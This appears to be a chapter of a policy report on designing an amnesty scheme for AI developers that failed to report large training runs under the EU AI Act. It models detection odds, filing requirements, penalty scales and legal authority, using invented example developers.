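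The incidents also exposed a disagreement about which developers the law covers. Some lawyers think the AI Act applies only to models on the market, and four members of the European Parliament have complained that the Act leaves out research and testing. The Commission says it will not apply the rules during testing unless a model escapes and affects the European market. A developer whose model never leaves its laboratory may therefore have no European violation to declare.

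### Do careless disclosures help to find the rest?

The evidence so far suggests that a scheme would mostly attract developers that were careless or already exposed, and would miss the ones a regulator most wants to find. Defenders of such schemes reasonably reply that investigators would no longer have to search for the developers that come forward, and could concentrate on the rest.

Suppose 200 companies own or rent enough chips to have passed the threshold. Ten have hidden a run deliberately, 30 have an undeclared run through carelessness, and 160 have done nothing wrong. The regulator can't tell them apart and can investigate 20 companies a year. If it chooses at random, the chance that it investigates any one of them is

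number of investigations ÷ number of companies still under suspicion

| Situation | Companies still under suspicion | Chance of investigation |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 200 | 10% |
| The 30 careless developers report | 170 | 12% |
| They report, and 110 innocent companies show what their chips did | 60 | 33% |

The disclosures alone barely help, because careless developers are a small part of the pool. The large gain comes from innocent companies clearing themselves. Erben and colleagues suggest that they could do this by asking their cloud companies for usage records and submitting them as proof of compliance. At 33 per cent, the developer in the standard example would do better to accept a full waiver than to stay hidden. The scheme would then reach some deliberate concealers too, if the offer stayed open long enough for them to see the pool shrink.

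The reply is stronger if the regulator starts with a better list. It might, for example, compare chip sales with declared runs and find 50 companies with a large unexplained gap. These are the same ten concealers and 30 careless developers, plus ten innocent companies. If the regulator can carry out 20 investigations, each company has a 40 per cent chance of being investigated. If the 30 careless developers then report, only 20 companies remain and the regulator can investigate them all.

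Checking the paperwork takes staff time, however. In the larger example, 140 companies send in disclosures or records. If checking each one takes a tenth as much work as an investigation, the regulator has time for only six of its usual 20 investigations that year. Spread over the remaining 60 companies, those six give each a 10 per cent chance of being investigated, the same as with no scheme. In the second year, all 20 investigations can go to the 54 companies not yet cleared or investigated, and the chance rises to 37 per cent. A regulator that expected immediate results might therefore end the scheme too soon.

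The calculation also assumes that an investigation always finds a hidden run. If investigations succeed only half the time, the 33 per cent falls to 17 per cent, and a full waiver is no longer enough to persuade the standard developer to disclose. Forged usage records would have a similar effect, because they would let concealers leave the pool along with innocent developers.

Most importantly, the pool contains only companies the regulator has heard of. A state project or a buyer of diverted chips may not be among the 200, and its risk of being caught stays the same however many others come forward. Careless developers who come forward can still help the regulator find such projects if they have to name their suppliers, as Americans with hidden accounts named their banks.

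## How would a scheme for AI developers be built?

A scheme's terms partly determine whether any developers come forward besides careless ones and those that already expect to be found. A regulator has about ten terms to settle, but first it has to decide when to make the offer.

### Enforcement before the offer

Benedek, Grote and colleagues (2022) set out principles for tax schemes in *Voluntary Disclosure Programs*, a technical note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The main one is that a government should first strengthen its enforcement and make sure taxpayers know about it. In their view, a government without modern auditing and good access to information shouldn't open a programme, while one with excellent information hardly needs to. A programme is therefore most useful when the authority has gained enough evidence to worry evaders but not enough to identify them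 all.

The EU's AI Office can demand documents, but it hasn't publicly shown that it can find a training run nobody has reported. It would do better to obtain chip-sales or cloud records and finish at least one enforcement case before offering an amnesty. Benedek and colleagues also suggest announcing, before the deadline, a task force to investigate people who haven't come forward. Waiting has a real drawback, because hidden models stay unsecured while the regulator prepares. But an amnesty without a credible threat of detection would probably fail, and the IMF note warns against repeating one.

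### Who can apply, and until when?

Limiting the scheme to runs that took place before a past cut-off date stops developers from hiding new runs in order to use it. The regulator also has to decide how close a developer can be to getting caught before its disclosure no longer counts as voluntary.

The Dutch tax authority requires a disclosure to arrive before officials know what the taxpayer left out. South Africa excluded people already under investigation, and then had trouble proving that applicants had known about the investigation. Benedek and colleagues conclude that such a rule works only if officials can show that the investigation had begun before the application arrived. As an alternative, they suggest admitting people under investigation at a much higher penalty.

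An AI regulator could avoid the South African problem by lodging a dated list of suspected runs with an independent body, such as an auditor, and updating it as evidence arrives. Relief would then depend on the list instead of on what the developer knew:

- a general letter to many companies changes nothing
- a credible tip about the developer's model halves the relief
- a formal request for information about that model ends eligibility.

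The Commission can already make such requests, as the European Commission's *Article 91* page explains. Tips may also come from customers, because the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model report its provider. A developer won't know whether a customer has complained, so it can't be sure which rate it will get. It still has a reason to apply, because it would keep half the relief even if a customer had complained.

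A single disclosure window seems best for old runs. Tax windows typically last six to nine months, and Benedek and colleagues want them to be long enough for officials to approve some applications before the deadline, so that others can see that applying is safe. Six months might be enough for AI because there would be few applicants. Developers will still make honest mistakes after the window closes, so they need a narrow, permanent way to disclose them.

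The two groups need different terms. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, so a blameless developer needs no waiver. But under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), providers should monitor their compute throughout a model's life. Few miscounts will therefore be blameless, and the non-wilful track would mostly serve negligent developers.

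To enter the non-wilful track, a developer should produce a dated record of the mistake, such as the spreadsheet that left out part of the training, and a signed statement from a senior executive about who knew what and when. Some honest developers will have kept poor records, so the regulator could put doubtful cases on the wilful track, which offers less relief, rather than refuse them.

### What the developer files

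For an ordinary notification, the European Commission's guidelines ask for little more than a compute estimate to two significant figures and a description of how the provider reached it. A late filing has to contain more because officials must reconstruct a training run that has already finished. Erben and colleagues include guidance on documenting a compute measurement, which a scheme could extend to cover late filings.

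| Part of the filing | Contents | Use to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Type, number and location of the chips, and who supplied them | Comparison with sales and cloud records |
| Efficiency | Share of peak speed achieved, with logs | Checks what is often the largest guess in the estimate |
| Method | Hardware and parameter estimates, and anything left out | Shows the counting error |
| Duration and timeline | Dates of each training stage, of crossing the threshold and of release | Shows how late the notification is |
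| Discovery | Who found the omission, and who knew earlier | Decides the track |
| Present state | Location of all copies, access, users and past incidents | Shows the current danger |
| Other runs | A signed list of every other large run | Makes hiding a second run a false statement |

The developer could send its name, the model's name and a rough figure within two weeks of discovery, and the rest within 60 days. The American export-control procedure splits disclosures similarly but allows 180 days for the second part, which is a long time to leave a powerful model unexamined.

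The guidelines also give the Commission's answers to most of the counting questions that left some developers in doubt. The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data isn't publicly accessible, even if some of it is later discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. When a developer merges models, it adds up the compute used for each. Merging ten separately trained models of 10^25 FLOP each would therefore give a total of 10^26 FLOP, which is higher than the figure Erben and colleagues recommended. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments doesn't count.

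Providers can use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. An honest developer could therefore report 10^25 FLOP for a run that took 1.3 × 10^25. The regulator shouldn't treat a missing notification in that range as concealment unless the developer chose the low figure on purpose.

### How officials check it

The IMF note proposes a central unit for tax disclosures, perhaps chaired by a retired judge. Two officials from different authorities would decide each ordinary case, and the whole unit would decide refusals and appeals. This makes it harder for one official to sell relief or withhold it unfairly. An AI regulator could pair an engineer with an enforcement lawyer, neither from the team that normally supervises the developer.

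The pair would compare the filing with outside records and could then test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page says the Commission can appoint independent experts for such evaluations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, lets the Commission demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the computers that host it. Full evaluations are slow, so officials might reserve them for the largest training runs and for filings that seem inconsistent.

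A false filing has to carry a penalty. Article 101 allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request, but it is less clear that this covers voluntary filings. Officials could remove the doubt by replying to each first notice with a formal request for the same information. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can also reopen closed proceedings if it relied on incomplete or misleading information.

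### How relief shrinks with delay

Benedek and colleagues advise governments to reduce penalties substantially but not remove them, out of fairness to people who paid on time. They also report that some schemes charge more the longer applicants wait. The table applies both ideas to the invented developer from earlier chapters, assuming it deliberately hid a run before the cut-off and faces a €60 million fine and €20 million of overdue work.

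| When it declares | Share of the fine waived | Fine paid | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–2 | 90% | €6 million | 33% |
| Months 3–4 | 75% | €15 million | 44% |
| Months 5–6 | 50% | €30 million | 63% |

A full waiver would draw in developers that put their chance of discovery at 25 per cent or more. The small fine in the first row raises that threshold to 33 per cent, so the scheme would lose developers whose estimates fall in between. The €15 million in the second row equals the value of the head start the developer gained by skipping the work. Paying it would leave the developer no better off than if it had complied on time, which competitors would probably consider fair.

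Rising charges also conflict with the advice to let applicants see the first approvals, because a cautious developer that waits for them would pay more. A leak in month five would also frighten developers just when the terms were least attractive. One remedy is to let the short first notice fix the rate, so that a developer can secure the 90 per cent before it has finished its calculations. The regulator should also publish the scale as a formula, since taxpayers should be able to calculate what they will owe, according to the IMF note.

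### The model and its secrets in the meantime

A full hold on deployment while officials check the filing could discourage disclosure. A partial hold would instead require the developer to secure every copy of the model within three days and take no new customers until it has tested the model for the most dangerous abilities. The developer would have to withdraw the model only if those tests or an incident gave reason to.

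The implementing regulation gives the Commission a stronger power to keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points, on first view, to an infringement. This could frighten developers, because a developer that discloses has admitted the infringement, and the Commission would only have to show urgency. A scheme should state what kinds of test result or incident would lead the Commission to use this power against a discloser.

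Benedek and colleagues recommend that tax schemes let only designated officials see disclosures and publish only totals. Complete secrecy isn't possible in the EU, because the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but the list doesn't have to show that a notification was late.

The Commission could also use developer A's disclosure to build a case against developer B. Under the implementing regulation, B's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, though only for that case and related ones. Anyone who volunteers documents for proceedings is taken to have agreed to this. Inspectors could limit the risk by examining weights and logs at the developer's premises and taking away only a summary. An independent custodian would then need to keep a sealed copy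 of the logs in case the inspectors had to check something again.

The IMF note proposes erasing the records of unsuccessful applicants. An AI regulator can't forget an unsecured model it has learned about, but it could promise not to use a rejected filing as evidence for a fine. It would keep the right to act on the danger and to impose a fine based on evidence it found elsewhere.

### Other authorities, and the time after the window

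Tax programmes normally protect people only against tax penalties, and Benedek and colleagues insist that prosecutors should still handle bribery, money laundering and other crimes. An AI scheme with the same limit would offer little to a developer that had used smuggled chips. The regulator could ask export-control agencies, prosecutors and other AI regulators to state in writing what they would do about a disclosure, and then publish their answers, including refusals. If two authorities insist on a fine, each could count what the developer pays the other towards its own fine, as the American authorities did for Bosch.

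The note also advises against making applicants name the advisers who helped them, because those advisers might talk clients out of applying. This is a good reason not to make a developer name its lawyers. But a scheme should require the developer to name its chip resellers and data-centre operators, because they have less influence over whether it applies and their names could lead to other hidden runs.

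Developers who have not disclosed by the time the window closes have to face worse terms. Benedek and colleagues would treat failure to use the programme as an aggravating factor, unless something outside the person's control prevented them from using it. A waiver also attracts more developers if they expect the maximum fine without it, and a regulator can make that expectation credible only by imposing such a fine on someone.

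The final European regulation keeps the five-year limit on fines, but for continuing conduct the period begins only when the conduct ends. This favours the regulator more than the draft rules suggested. The Commission hasn't said that a missing notification counts as continuing conduct, but if it does, the five years would begin only when the developer reports, and a developer that stayed silent could still be fined however much time had passed.

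### A developer three months late

Suppose the invented developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s in December 2026. Each chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. In 25 days the cluster performs 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, so the developer notifies nobody. In February 2027 it spends another 18 days on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the same cluster. This adds 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

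The developer thought of the February work as product development. Under the Commission's guidelines, any later training by the same provider counts as part of the same model, so the model passed 10^25 FLOP on 5 February and the notification was due by 19 February. The model went on sale in March. On 19 May an engineer preparing a routine report added together the compute used in the two stages. Even at the bottom of the 30 per cent margin, the total was just above 10^25, so the developer couldn't blame an imprecise estimate.

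Under the scheme described here, it would then have to meet these deadlines.

| Time after discovery | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| 3 days | Preserves all logs and emails, secures every copy of the model and stops taking new customers |
| 2 weeks | Sends the first notice, with its name, the model's name, the figure of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the method |
| 60 days | Sends the full filing and the results of tests for the most dangerous abilities |
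| 120 days | Finishes the risk assessment and the measures that follow from it |

The full filing contains the chip logs for both stages and the rental contract for the cluster. It also checks the compute figure for the December stage with an estimate based on parameters and training data. Multiplying the model's 100 billion parameters by its 14 trillion training tokens, and then by six, gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the hardware figure. The filing also includes the January planning sheet, which is the best evidence that the omission was a mistake because it has no line for later training.

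The regulator waives the whole fine, up to €60 million, for the late notification and the safety work missing from February to May. The developer must still do the €20 million of work. If it kept no copy of the model from before the February stage, it can't test that version and only has to record the gap. New customers can sign up once officials have read the 60-day results. The regulator issues the written waiver only after the 120-day check, and can withdraw it if the filing turns out to be false.

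Now suppose the developer had hidden the run on purpose. In February an engineer warned that the total would pass the threshold, and an executive moved the later training to a separate account so that it wouldn't appear in the figures. The developer would have to do the same work by the same deadlines, but its fine would be different.

| Case | Fine | Fine plus overdue work | Detection probability needed |
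|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake, reported within two weeks | None | €20 million | 25% |
| Deliberate, but a year earlier and declared early in the window | €6 million | €26 million | 33% |
| Deliberate, in February 2027 | €45 million | €65 million | 81% |
| Deliberate, and the regulator finds it | €60 million | €80 million | – |

The February 2027 run falls after the cut-off, so the developer gets only the one-quarter reduction for later runs. It probably won't report unless it is almost sure of being caught. The stop on new customers would raise the required probabilities somewhat, except perhaps in the third case, where the fine makes up most of the cost.

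A developer that deliberately concealed its work will be tempted to claim that it belongs in the first row. To do so, it would have to produce a planning record with an innocent omission, keep the engineer quiet and explain the separate account. If the February warning came to light later, the developer would lose the waiver and could face a further fine for misleading the Commission. An honest developer will also be tempted to stay silent once the engineer has added up the figures. Its silence would then be deliberate, but if it put its chance of discovery at 10 per cent, it would still save money by saying nothing.

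### Could a regulator promise this today?

The European Commission could promise part of an amnesty. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, it "may" impose fines and must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider has made. The article neither provides for nor prohibits a discount for self-reporting. The Commission set up its cartel leniency programmes by publishing notices on how it would use its power to fine, and it could probably do the same here.

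Under Article 93, a provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer, during a structured dialogue, to take measures against that risk. The European Commission can then make the offer binding and declare no further grounds for action. This would suit the overdue safety work, but it is unclear from the article whether the declaration also rules out a fine for the late notification.

A Commission notice would have limits. The 2025 guidelines announce fines for providers that aren't fully compliant on 2 August 2026, so the Commission would have to publicly change its position to offer an amnesty window for training runs hidden before that date. Fines must also be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and a competitor could argue that a near-total waiver for deliberate concealment is none of these. If a developer challenges a reduced fine, the Court of Justice can raise it as well as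 lower it.

Other parts of the scheme would need legislation. The Commission can't excuse a developer from its duties under the AI Act, raise the maximum fine for developers that stayed silent, or bind national courts and foreign authorities. It also can't stop a copyright holder from asking a court for a disclosed document. A scheme based only on a notice could work for the honest developer in the example, which mainly fears the Commission's fine, but it would offer much less to a developer with smuggled chips or disputed training data.

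New York's penalty provisions probably allow both the registration office and the Attorney General to seek less than the full penalty, and each could publish a policy on when it would do so. Companies might not be able to enforce such a policy, as with the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy. Binding both offices to a discount would probably require amending the law. California's officials may have similar freedom, but they have less use for it because the state doesn't require developers to report individual training runs.

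### How to judge success

The number of filings is easy to count and says little. Suppose two schemes produced these results.

| | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 40 | 5 |
| Developers the regulator hadn't known about | 1 | 3 |
| Undeclared compute brought into view | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Models with overdue safety work finished and checked | 2 | 5 |

Scheme A has eight times as many filings as Scheme B, but most are late paperwork from companies the regulator was already supervising, while Scheme B has revealed 15 times as much compute and made more models safer. If the regulator lodges a dated list of suspects before the amnesty window opens, it can prove which names were new. The regulator should count safety work only after someone has checked it, and should record how many days passed between the first notice and the model being secured.

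Benedek and colleagues recommend monthly reports on a programme's progress. If there were only a few applicants, monthly totals could reveal who they were, so an AI regulator might publish ranges or wait until the disclosure window has closed.

None of these measures shows how many runs remain hidden. To estimate that, the regulator could inspect a random sample of large chip owners after the window closes. If it inspected 50 out of 200 and found two undeclared runs, it would estimate about eight across the whole group. With so few cases, the true number could easily be half or double that. The regulator could repeat the inspections two years later. A rise in undeclared runs begun after the scheme would suggest that developers expected another amnesty.
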